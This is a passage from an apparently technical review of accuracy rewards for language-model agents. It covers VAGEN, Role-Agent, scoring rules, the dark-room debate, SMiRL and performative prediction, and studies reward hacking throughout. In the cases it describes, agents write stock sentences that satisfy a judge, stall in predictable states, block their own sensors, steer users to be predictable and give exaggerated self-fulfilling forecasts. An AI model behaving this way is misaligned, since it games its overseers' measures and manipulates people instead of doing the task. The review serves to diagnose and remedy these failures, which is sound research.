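Here ŝₜ is the agent's description of the current state, ŝₜ₊₁ its prediction of the next one, and m a match score between 0 and 1. A Sokoban episode lasts at most three turns, so perfect predictions add at most 1.5 to the return, while solving the puzzle adds 10. An agent that can solve the puzzle therefore has little reason to leave it unsolved just to make its predictions easier.

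The full version of VAGEN also changes how rewards reach the tokens. The basic version assigns the rewards for the whole episode to the last token, so feedback about one turn gets mixed up with the results of the others. The full version calculates an advantage for each turn:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

δₜ is the temporal-difference error for that turn, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how much the errors of later turns count. VAGEN adds this advantage at the turn's last token and passes it back through the others. The agent writes its action last, so the action receives this credit before the prediction does. A more accurate prediction therefore raises the advantage of the action that came with it. Later accuracy rewards can also flow back to earlier actions, including actions that led to more predictable situations.

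The basic version already requires the agent to describe and predict, but rewards it only for its output format and task performance. The table compares the basic version's test scores with those of the full version.

| Task | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| FrozenLake, a grid with holes to avoid | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Indoor navigation | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Robot arm | 0.91 | 0.97 |
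| Reproducing images in code | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Sokoban accounts for 60% of the total gain. The image task has no accuracy reward, so its small gain comes from the new credit assignment alone.

The response format made a larger difference than these two changes together. Agents that could reason freely averaged 0.67, while agents that had to describe the current state and predict the next one averaged 0.76. Agents that had to make a prediction without a description averaged only 0.68, although this format raised the robot-arm score from 0.66 to 0.82. Agents may therefore benefit from making predictions even without a reward for accuracy.

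Wang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two changes. The new credit assignment alone gave large but uneven gains, and training could become unstable in tasks without frequent, accurate rewards along the way. The accuracy reward alone consistently improved on the basic version, but the coarse credit assignment limited its effect. These comparisons use success during training, which can be misleading. In the robot-arm task, the basic and full versions had similar success in training, but the full version did better on the test.

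The strongest evidence for the accuracy reward comes from Sokoban. When Li and colleagues added only the new credit assignment to agents that reasoned freely, the success rate stayed at 0.43. When they removed the judge's reward from full VAGEN, the success rate fell to 0.63, close to the basic version's 0.61. Most of the Sokoban gain therefore seems to depend on the judge's reward. But the judge also rewards descriptions of the current state, and these may have helped more than the predictions did.

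The gain in Sokoban varied between models. With full VAGEN, a seven-billion-parameter version of the same model improved from 0.63 to 0.92, but InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from another family, improved only from 0.36 to 0.39.

### Generic answers that satisfied VAGEN's judge

VAGEN's agents described their surroundings in varied ways early in training but later settled on stock sentences. In FrozenLake, where the player has to reach a gift, agents often wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift". In one example the player had reached it, but in another the gift was still above the player and to the right.

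This sentence should earn the accuracy reward whenever the agent succeeds, because the FrozenLake judge is told to accept any prediction once the player has reached the goal. Otherwise, the judge is told to reject predictions that don't give the direction between the player and the goal. The Sokoban judge is also told to accept any prediction once the box is on its target. In these cases the accuracy reward is just a small extra task reward, 0.5 compared with 10 for success. It probably explains little of VAGEN's improvement, but accepting any prediction after success makes the judge's score a poor measure of how well the agent predicts.

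In the navigation task, agents late in training wrote sentences such as "I will move forward-left to reach the pot." This is a plan that happens to give the pot's direction. The judge's instructions require little more than the direction, so the agent can leave out everything else it would see after moving.

Agents settled on stock phrases with or without the accuracy reward, so repetition alone doesn't prove they were gaming the judge. Wang and colleagues found the gaming especially evident with the new credit assignment. Better credit assignment helps an agent maximise any reward, including one with loopholes.

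In one of two countermeasures, a language model only converts the prediction into a structured list of objects and relations. A program then compares this list with the true state and calculates an F1 score, so the language model no longer decides whether the prediction is right. A vague prediction scores badly because its list is short and misses most of the facts.

The other countermeasure is a penalty for repeating wrong answers. The system tracks the agent's most frequent sentences. In Sokoban, it subtracts 0.1 if a response matches one of them and has an F1 score below 0.7. An agent can still repeat a correct sentence, which is sensible because the same situation should get the same description. But the penalty would therefore not discourage an agent from returning to the blank room and correctly predicting the same observation every time.

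### Role-Agent: multiplying the task reward

Role-Agent asks the agent for a prediction after it has chosen each action. The same language model predicts the observations over the next H steps, where H is 5% of the maximum length of an episode. That is one step in WebShop and two or three in ALFWorld. A program compares each prediction with the real observation by finding the longest matching sequence of text, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The prediction score P is the sum of these scores, with a discount for later steps, and the reward for the action is

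R = R_task · (1 + P)

R_task is the discounted task reward that follows the action. If the rollout fails, R_task is 0 and so is R, however good the predictions were. Wang and colleagues chose multiplication because adding P would reward failed rollouts for plausible predictions. In the earlier GRPO example, a tiny accuracy bonus gave two of sixteen failed rollouts the same advantage as a success. Under Role-Agent's rule, all sixteen would receive a reward of 0, so every advantage would be zero.

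Predictable successes still receive higher rewards than unpredictable ones. Role-Agent builds on GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken in the same state. Suppose two rollouts pass through the same state, choose different actions and both succeed after the same number of steps. With a one-step prediction and no discounting, prediction scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give rewards of 1.9 and 1.3. Subtracting the mean of 1.6 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.3 gives advantages of +1 and −1.

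Role-Agent adds a second advantage that compares whole rollouts by whether they succeeded. If half of the rollouts succeeded, each success gets +1, so the two actions total +2 and 0. If all of them succeeded, the second advantage is zero and the totals stay at +1 and −1. Training then makes the action with −1 less likely, even though it led to success, because its result was harder to predict.

Comparing actions within one state removes some of this bias, because a rollout then gains nothing from passing through a state where every action has a predictable result. But some actions from the same state can be more predictable than others. If an agent can succeed either by walking to a countertop it has already seen or by opening a cabinet for the first time, walking to the countertop scores higher.

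Wang and colleagues' training formula applies the advantage to the action and has no term for the text of the prediction, so it doesn't directly reinforce correct predictions. The agent's prediction score can still rise if the agent chooses actions with more predictable results, or if learning to act also improves its predictions.

The text-overlap score also rewards stock phrases. In one ALFWorld rollout, the agent opens a cabinet and reads that it is open and contains a bar of soap. If the agent had predicted a cloth instead, it could still have matched every other word while missing the object it was supposed to find. On 200 ALFWorld rollouts, the average prediction score was about 0.60 before training and rose to between 0.70 and 0.80. Much of the initial score probably came from the fixed wording of the environment's replies.

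In the same 200 rollouts, the prediction score correlated with success at 0.41. This could be because agents succeed more often when they understand their actions, or because easy tasks produce both more successes and more predictable observations.

### Separating prediction from task selection

Role-Agent's second component changes which tasks the agent practises. The language model classifies each failed rollout by type of mistake, such as forgetting to clean an object before putting it away. It then finds earlier tasks that produced similar mistakes and returns them to the training set. The table shows how each component affected the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

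| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| GiGPO with prediction scores | 87.5% | 66.9% |
| GiGPO with task selection | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Role-Agent, with both | 90.9% | 71.9% |

Prediction scores alone added 0.8 points in ALFWorld and 1.9 in WebShop. Both gains are between one and two standard deviations of GiGPO's results over three runs (0.6 and 1.1 points), so chance may account for part of them. When the agent also had task selection, prediction scores added 2.9 and 3.6 points. The two components seem to work better together, but it is unclear why.

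The complete system raised a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate from 90.8% to 93.8% in ALFWorld and from 72.8% to 77.1% in WebShop. The largest ALFWorld gain, 13.6 points, was on chores that involve finding and placing two objects. These figures don't measure the two components' separate effects.

Predicting further ahead made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse. When the prediction horizon H was 10% of the maximum episode length, the success rate was 90.2% in ALFWorld and 68.5% in WebShop. At 20%, the rates fell to 75.6% and 62.3%, below GiGPO's. Wang and colleagues suggest that long predictions fill the model's context, distract it from planning and encourage guesswork and reward hacking. Another possible cause is that a longer horizon gives prediction more weight in the reward, because P adds up the scores for all H steps. Using the average score instead would show whether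 the length of the predictions or their weight lowered the success rates.

### Isolating the effect of the accuracy reward

RWML is the cleanest test of whether learning to predict helps an agent act, because the agent cannot improve its prediction score by acting differently. Its 6.9-point advantage over the task reward alone in ALFWorld could still have more than one explanation. The RWML agents had an extra stage of training, but so did the supervised agents, which gained nothing from it, so extra exposure to the transitions is not enough to explain the advantage. A stricter comparison would put other agents through the same RWML stage with rewards based on mismatched observations or coin flips, then train them on the task. If they also reached about 88%, accurate prediction would not be the reason for the gain.

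VAGEN's results suggest that the judge's reward can help, at least in Sokoban, but they don't separate the effect of rewarding descriptions of the current state from that of rewarding predictions of the next one. Researchers could test the effect of the prediction reward by removing it while keeping the description reward and the new credit assignment. The judge would also have to stop accepting every prediction after a success, because otherwise removing the prediction reward would also remove part of the task reward.

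A useful control for Role-Agent would shuffle the prediction scores among successful actions. Each action's task reward would still get a multiplier from the same range, but the multiplier would no longer depend on how well the agent had predicted that action's result. If this version did as well as the original, the gain would come from varying the size of the reward. If it did worse, the scores would contain useful information, which could be about the agent's skill or about which actions have predictable results.

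Researchers would also have to test VAGEN and Role-Agent on a fixed set of transitions, as RWML did, to find out whether they improve prediction itself. A high score on an agent's own rollouts is not enough, since the household agents that Wang trained with a standard accuracy reward predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

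## Why might an agent rewarded for accuracy seek easy predictions?

An agent that both acts and predicts can earn more accuracy reward by predicting better or by choosing actions with more predictable results. A designer can pick a scoring rule under which honest forecasts do best, but every such rule still gives more reward when outcomes are easy to predict than when they are hard to predict.

### Why honest forecasts favour easy outcomes

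A scoring rule S(q, i) gives a score to a forecast q when outcome i happens. The forecast is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. Suppose that outcomes follow the true distribution p, and let S(q; p) be the forecast's average score. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues call a rule proper if

S(p; p) ≥ S(q; p) for all p and q

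A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probabilities scores at least as well, on average, as any other forecast. It is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average.

The log score, log qᵢ, is strictly proper. It is the log loss with its sign reversed, so its average splits into the same two parts:

S(q; p) = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ q)

An honest forecaster with perfect knowledge reports q = p. The KL term is then zero, and the expected score is

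S(p; p) = Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ = −H(p)

An agent that chooses an action a also chooses an outcome distribution pₐ, and the most it can expect to score is −H(pₐ), where H is entropy. It does best by choosing the action whose outcome distribution has the lowest entropy and then forecasting honestly. A forecaster who cannot affect the outcome can do no better than forecast honestly. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, an assumption McCarthy spelled out in 1956.

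In the three-option example, an agent with a perfect world model receives the task reward minus β times the log loss. The options are worth:

- A (blank room): 0
- B (workshop): 0.2 − 1.386β
- C (random screen): −2.773β

The blank room scores higher than the workshop when β is above about 0.144. The workshop is worth 0.061 at β = 0.1 and −0.077 at β = 0.2. The curiosity reward had the same threshold only because, in this example, the gap in log loss between the screen and the workshop is the same as the gap between the workshop and the blank room.

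Using another proper scoring rule would change the threshold but not remove it. Under any proper scoring rule, a perfect forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the true probabilities, and such a function peaks where one outcome is certain. The quadratic score, 2qᵢ − Σⱼ qⱼ², gives a perfect forecaster 1 in the blank room, 0.25 in the workshop and 0.0625 at the screen. The agent then does best in the blank room once β exceeds 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267.

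As with curiosity, a small β stops the agent from preferring the blank room only if it has already found the task reward in the workshop. Until then, it prefers the blank room at every positive β. Inexperience makes this worse, because the KL term is usually largest in places the agent has rarely visited. The accuracy reward steers the agent away from those places, so its world model doesn't get the data it needs to improve. Rewarding learning progress would avoid this, since the blank room gives no more reward once the model has learned it.

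In longer episodes, small rewards for accuracy can add up to more than the task reward. Suppose an agent has 40 steps and earns 0.1 for each correct prediction. If it stands still and correctly predicts that nothing will change, it earns 4. If it finishes a chore in ten steps, gets half its predictions right and ends the episode, it earns only 1.5, with 1 for the chore and 0.5 for accuracy. Penalizing the agent for errors instead would remove the reason to stall but give it a reason to end difficult episodes early.

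### Would the agent's expectations keep it out of the dark room?

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about a similar problem in theories of the brain. The free-energy principle, most closely associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that organisms minimise free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. Surprise here means the negative log-probability that an organism's model assigns to what it senses. Critics ask why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

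Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, Friston, distinguishes the entropy of the sensory input, H(s), from average surprise relative to the organism's model m, which the paper writes as H(s | m). A dark room has low H(s), but an animal that expects light, food and company will find it surprising and leave. The room suits only creatures that have evolved to expect it, such as cave dwellers.

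To apply this reply to the three-option example, suppose the agent has a fixed expectation about what it will see. It assigns probability 0.24 to each of the four workshop observations and 0.02 to the blank room, and divides the remaining 0.02 equally among the sixteen images on the screen. Its surprise is 1.43 nats in the workshop, 3.91 in the blank room and 6.68 at the screen, so it goes to the workshop.

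The expectation in this example is about where the agent will end up, whereas an accuracy reward usually scores the prediction of what follows a given action. Once the agent has decided to enter the blank room, its world model predicts the blank room perfectly and the log loss is zero. The expectation must also stay fixed, because an agent that kept updating it from its own observations would come to expect the blank room after a long stay there.

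*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) argues that Friston's reply explains too little. Hunger would not make a surprise-minimising animal leave the room, because growing hunger is easy to predict. If the animal leaves because it predicts that it doesn't stay in dark rooms, then a suitable prediction could explain any behaviour. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding, which Noam Chomsky criticised as either false or empty.

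Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, makes a related point with robots that film football. All the robots minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently, so they react differently when a pink blob appears in the picture. One does nothing, another wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and a third recognises a pink elephant and flees.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that organisms make optimistic predictions and act to fulfil them. A starving animal's body still predicts adequate blood sugar, and this prediction makes the animal look for food. They accept that their account does not essentially distinguish goals from predictions. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the account still relies on desires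 but calls them predictions. They add that people often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to intervene, but if people acted to fulfil their predictions, that expectation would lead to more drinking.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues give a different defence in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period will explore now, even if this causes some surprise, because what it learns will reduce surprise later. The formula for expected free energy includes a term for information gain, which works much like a curiosity reward. Sun and Firestone object that the defence doesn't specify how long the period should be. Prediction error alone would also give an agent no reason to explore if it could stay in the blank room permanently, because it already predicts everything it would see there.

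Whatever brains do, an artificial agent that minimises surprise relative to a fixed expectation p*(o) has reward log p*(o) for observation o. Conversely, if there are finitely many observations, a designer can turn any reward r(o) into an expectation by making p*(o) proportional to e^r(o). So choosing the right expectation is as hard as choosing the right reward. The critics' point applies fully here, since the designer's choice of p* is why the agent goes to the workshop.

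### When seeking predictability helps

In some environments an idle agent soon loses control of events, so it has to work to keep them predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise in environments of this kind. At each step, a simple statistical model estimates how likely each state is, based on the states seen so far in the episode. The reward is the log-probability of the new state:

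rₜ = log p(sₜ; θₜ₋₁)

Here θₜ₋₁ stands for the model's parameters before the new state is added to its data. The policy also receives the model's parameters as input, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change what counts as familiar. This reward measures how familiar a state is rather than how well the agent predicted the result of its action, but it favours stable surroundings in the same way.

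In the block-stacking game Tetris, new pieces keep falling and pile up unless the player clears complete rows. An agent trained only to minimise surprise learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained with a penalty for losing. In the 3D game Doom, surprise-minimising agents learned to dodge fireballs, and simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit them. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly in the same tests, building ever more varied piles of blocks in Tetris and jumping off the cliff in the robot simulation.

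Agents trained to minimise surprise sometimes still explored. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and the doors to a safe room moved between episodes. The trained agent searched for the doors, which led to more surprise at first but much less later. It learned to do this only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting rarely seen states.

Berseth and colleagues also compared the entropy of the states that different agents visited, to measure which environments suit their method. In Tetris, the surprise minimiser's entropy was 11.9 below a random agent's, while a novelty seeker's was only 1.5 above it. In the Atari game Berzerk, the surprise minimiser's was only 2.9 below the random agent's, while the novelty seeker's was 17.2 above it. Random play was already fairly predictable in Berzerk, so minimising surprise required little skill. They expected their method to do poorly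 on most Atari games, and they warn that it may find trivial solutions in static environments.

ALFWorld is static, because the plates stay where they are until the agent moves them. The success in Tetris is therefore weak evidence that household agents won't seek easy predictions, and Wang's household agent did collapse under standard GRPO.

Two further SMiRL experiments support the idea that an expectation can serve as a goal. When the researchers filled the Tetris agent's memory with pictures of a particular arrangement of blocks, it tried to build that arrangement. A walking robot learned faster and fell less often when its model started with eight recordings of walking than when it started with an empty memory.

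Adding the surprise reward to a task reward also sped up learning in Doom and in walking, where unpredictable events such as falling are usually bad. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) tested the same combination in a simulation of energy use. A weight of about 0.12 on the surprise reward worked best, and energy use became steadier than with the task reward alone. One would expect such a reward to help here because steady use was part of what the designers wanted.

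### Blocking the sensor

An agent can also make its observations predictable by interfering with its sensors. Suppose the agent in the three-option example can cover its camera before it goes anywhere. Every observation is then black and the log loss is zero, so the workshop is worth whatever task reward the agent can earn without seeing. If covering the camera halves the workshop's task reward, the workshop is worth 0.1 with the camera covered and 0.2 − 1.386β with it uncovered. The agent does better with the camera covered once β exceeds about 0.072, half the value at which it would abandon the workshop if it could not cover the camera.

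In a thought experiment, Friston and colleagues mention blocking out sensory data as an absurd consequence of minimising surprise over raw input. They report no agent that did this. A command-line agent might do something similar by sending a program's output to a file it never opens.

### Making people more predictable

An agent rewarded for predicting what people do could improve its accuracy by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a news recommender that designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its predictions by learning its users' tastes, but also by driving away users with unusual tastes and narrowing the interests of those who stay.

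Krueger and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms take such opportunities, using a simple prediction problem. A program predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, and its loss is the squared error. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. Without this effect, the best prediction would be zero for both. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total loss of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number raises the loss on that number to about 1.25 and cuts the loss on the other to zero.

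Ordinary gradient descent passed this test by predicting zero. It compares each prediction with a number the environment has already drawn, so it doesn't reward the program for making later numbers easier to predict. The researchers then added population-based training without changing the loss function. This method runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower losses and got copied, and the program often failed the test.

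Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner could gain from a behaviour but its training doesn't lead it to that behaviour. An auxiliary prediction loss hides the incentive to seek outcomes that are easy to predict, for the same reason that gradient descent passed the test. The incentive may reappear if developers train many agents and keep those with the lowest prediction error.

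In a simulated news service, recommenders selected by population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than those trained without it. The experiment demonstrates how learning algorithms can behave, but it isn't evidence about people, because the researchers programmed the simulated users to become more interested in whatever they saw.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

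A forecaster that takes no other actions can still influence outcomes if people respond to its predictions. Researchers call this performative prediction, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such forecasts may be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss once its own influence is taken into account. A performatively stable model best fits the data it produces, so retraining on those data would not change it.

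Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw more money when the prediction is higher. If the AI reports probability q, the real probability is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Suppose a bank's probability of failing is 10%, 60% or 90%. An honest forecast has an expected log score of −0.325 at 10% or 90%, and −0.673 at 60%. The expected score is therefore the same for a bank that will probably survive as for one that will probably fail.

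The AI can score even higher by being slightly dishonest. Under the log score, its best report is about a 97% chance of a run, which makes the actual chance about 94% and gives an expected score of −0.252. The best low report is about 5.5%, with a score of −0.301. An AI that cared only about its score would therefore make a run very likely and also overstate its probability.

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, the highest-scoring forecast is typically exaggerated. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this forecast almost never matches the probability it brings about, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. In their numerical simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

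Training that ignores the forecast's influence leads to honest forecasts, but not necessarily to good outcomes. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly retrains its AI to match what happened after the last forecast. Forecasts that start below 60% settle at 10%, and those that start above 60% settle at 90%. In either case, checking the forecasts against events wouldn't reveal that the forecasts had influenced those events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes.

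The evidence about self-fulfilling forecasts consists of proofs and toy simulations, which show that the incentive exists. Tests by Krueger and colleagues suggest that how far a trained forecaster would act on it depends on the training method.

### Which outcome to name when chance decides

Many accuracy rewards for language agents don't use a proper scoring rule. Under a pass-or-fail reward such as RWML's, the agent does best by naming only the most likely outcome, as in the earlier example of a command that might delete a user's files. If a lamp comes on 60% of the time, always predicting "on" earns 0.6 on average. Predicting "on" at random 60% of the time and "off" otherwise earns only 0.52, and a prediction that states the odds may not resemble either observation closely enough to earn anything.

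A pass-or-fail reward also favours easy places. If every observation in the three-option example counts as distinct, the best prediction earns, on average, 1 in the blank room, 0.25 in the workshop and 0.0625 at the screen. These values match those for the quadratic score, so the agent again abandons the workshop when β exceeds about 0.267.

The training algorithm can make a model overconfident even when the model reports probabilities and is rewarded with the log score, a combination that should fix the problem of unstated uncertainty. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded models with the log of the probability they gave to the actual outcome of yes-or-no questions. In the simplest experiment, each of 20 question categories had its own fixed chance of a "yes", and a tiny model learned to report a probability between 1% and 99% for each. When trained with GRPO,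 the model ended up reporting 1% whenever the true chance was below one half and 99% whenever it was above.

They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model on results from real experiments to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The table gives each method's calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the event happened. RLOO and PPO are other policy-gradient methods that don't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

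| Training method | Calibration error, simulated questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here means how often the model's probability was on the correct side of 50%. GRPO looks as good as the others by that measure, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the overconfidence.

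A group of two forecasts shows how the division causes this. Suppose the true chance is 70%, and the model samples forecasts of 70% and 80%. The 80% forecast scores 0.134 more than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 0.405 less if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.028 less, so the log score correctly favours 70%.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes these small gains and large losses equal in size. The higher forecast now gets an advantage of +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4. Training moves the model towards 80%, then towards 90% in the same way, and so on up to the limit.

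Bereket and Leskovec find a similar bias toward overconfidence in calculations with the quadratic score, and suspect that it affects strictly proper rules in general. Their models only made forecasts and had no influence on the outcomes, so the overconfidence is separate from the incentive to seek outcomes that are easy to predict. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards would fix only the overconfidence. An agent trained with standard GRPO could have both problems, which would make its forecasts a poor warning of unlikely accidents.

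### Remedies that cut the path from action to score

Krueger and colleagues' tests suggest checking whether a remedy still lets the agent's action affect its accuracy score. A small β does, and relies on the task reward to outweigh the effect. New scoring rules can reduce the incentive to manipulate, but only in restricted cases. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive in a model with two outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues find rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one when there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, as when predicting a page of text.

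During training, RWML has the model predict the results of actions already in its data, so the model can't raise its accuracy by choosing actions with predictable results. The incentive to choose such actions can return between rounds if the trained agent collects the next set of transitions and developers select agents by their accuracy on them. Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a common way to hide such incentives, but a potentially brittle one because practitioners may not know what would reveal them.

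A designer who needs live rollouts could apply the accuracy reward only to the prediction tokens and the task reward only to the action. The agent's choice of action would still affect the accuracy score, but training would give the action no credit for it. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive would be hidden but still present.

One model can act to earn the task reward while a separate model earns the accuracy reward for predicting what happens. The forecaster may also act, as long as its actions can't change the outcomes it predicts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to search the web and then estimate the probability of events such as a certain temperature in Dallas the next day. The system stores each forecast, looks up the result a day later and trains the agent on the forecast's score. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated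 over successive rounds.

The agent can't change the weather in Dallas by searching for information, and it doesn't choose its questions, so it can't make its predictions easier by influencing the outcome or picking easy questions. But forecasts about markets or elections could become self-fulfilling if people read them before the event. A separate actor would also have an incentive to make outcomes easier to predict if developers rewarded it for the forecaster's success.

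**Comparison with a baseline predictor.** A designer could pay the agent only for predicting better than some other model b. The agent's expected reward is then the baseline's loss minus its own:

[H(p) + KL(p ‖ b)] − [H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)] = KL(p ‖ b) − KL(p ‖ q)

Scoring the agent against a baseline cancels the entropy, so the agent gains nothing from low entropy itself, but it does gain by going where the baseline predicts worst. If the baseline spreads its probability evenly over all 21 observations in the three-option example, a perfect agent scores 3.045 in the blank room, 1.658 in the workshop and 0.272 at the screen, so it again does best by choosing the most predictable place. A perfect baseline would remove this bias, but it would leave nothing to learn from because no agent could beat it. Comparing the agent with a baseline changes which places are attractive, but the agent can still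 raise its score by choosing where to go.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents the most general proposal. The designer marks part of the environment, such as a user's preferences, as delicate, meaning that good values for it are hard to specify and deliberate interference could easily do harm. The agent then earns reward only for effects of its action that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the designer estimates what value the delicate part would have had after some default action, and uses that value in place of the actual one.

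In the paper's illustration, an agent must finish an errand before some ice cream melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes in the delicate part of the environment (here, whether the person is on the path) but has no incentive to cause them.

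Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea in the simulated news service. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. Context swapping, a remedy from Krueger and colleagues that rotates learners among copies of the environment, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end. Some drift occurred under every method, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users come to like what they see. Removing an agent's incentive to change people therefore may not stop it from changing them.

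For an accuracy reward, the delicate part would be whatever determines how predictable the outcomes are. In the three-option example, the designer could score the agent's forecast for a randomly chosen place, regardless of where the agent goes. A perfect forecaster's average loss would then be 1.386 nats whatever it did, so it would choose the workshop for the task reward at any β.

It is hard to find out what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects over several time steps without further assumptions. A designer with a good simulator can calculate them. Without one, recorded transitions are a practical substitute, since their outcomes are real and the agent can no longer change them.

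## When did an accuracy reward make language-model agents stop solving tasks?

Wang used none of these remedies in the experiments where household agents made near-perfect predictions but completed almost no tasks. The agents kept solving tasks when Wang trained them from the start without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

### How the experiments worked

The July 2026 study comprises 74 training runs with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the runs used ALFWorld, and the others used WebShop or HiddenRule-Gym, a synthetic world of rooms and devices whose hidden rules the agent has to work out. Wang wrote down predictions about the runs in advance, and several were wrong. A published digital fingerprint of each prediction lets readers check that none changed afterwards.

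At each step, the agent filled in its prediction form along with its action, and a program gave the form a score Φₜ between 0 and 1. The accuracy reward was the change in the score since the previous step:

rₜ = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

The coefficient λ was usually 0.1. Completing a chore gave a reward of 10, failing gave 0, and each invalid action subtracted 0.1. Each update used eight tasks with four attempts at each, and training lasted 150 updates. This is a quarter of the usual amount of training for ALFWorld, but all the runs being compared had the same amount.

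Over an episode, every score except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the accuracy rewards sum to λ(Φ_T − Φ₀). This sum is always between −0.1 and 0.1. Its maximum size is one per cent of the reward for completing a chore, so the accuracy reward looks too small to matter.

### What the collapsed agents did

The table shows success rates on 140 ALFWorld games after training with standard GRPO. Wang trained the four-billion-parameter model three times without the accuracy reward and twice with it.

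| Model size | Without accuracy reward | With accuracy reward | First check with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9% | 0.0% | Update 30 |
| 4 billion | 44.1% on average | 0.7% and 0.0% | Updates 85 and 55 |
| 8 billion | 45.0% | 0.0% | Update 65 |

Prediction accuracy reached 100% at all three sizes, and episodes ran to the 50-step limit. Eleven runs kept the accuracy reward at a constant weight under standard normalisation in ALFWorld or WebShop, and all eleven collapsed.

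The two larger models' success rates peaked within the first 25 updates, at 34.4% for the four-billion-parameter model and 40.6% for the eight-billion-parameter one. For a while, both were ahead of matching agents without the accuracy reward, so a short trial could have made the reward look useful. Wang had expected the smallest model to collapse first and the largest last, but the eight-billion-parameter model's success rate reached zero before that of any four-billion-parameter run. The revised explanation is that learning the task competes with learning to be predictable, and a more capable model does both faster.

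Wang also replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and a healthy one for 12 episodes each. The collapsed agent, which solved no tasks, visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Yet only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent, and it always filled in the prediction form properly.

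### The guarantee behind potential-based shaping

Wang's reward resembles potential-based reward shaping, a way of giving an agent extra feedback without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a number, called a potential, to every state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent is holding a plate and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1. Picking up the plate earns 1 and putting it down costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by doing both over and over.

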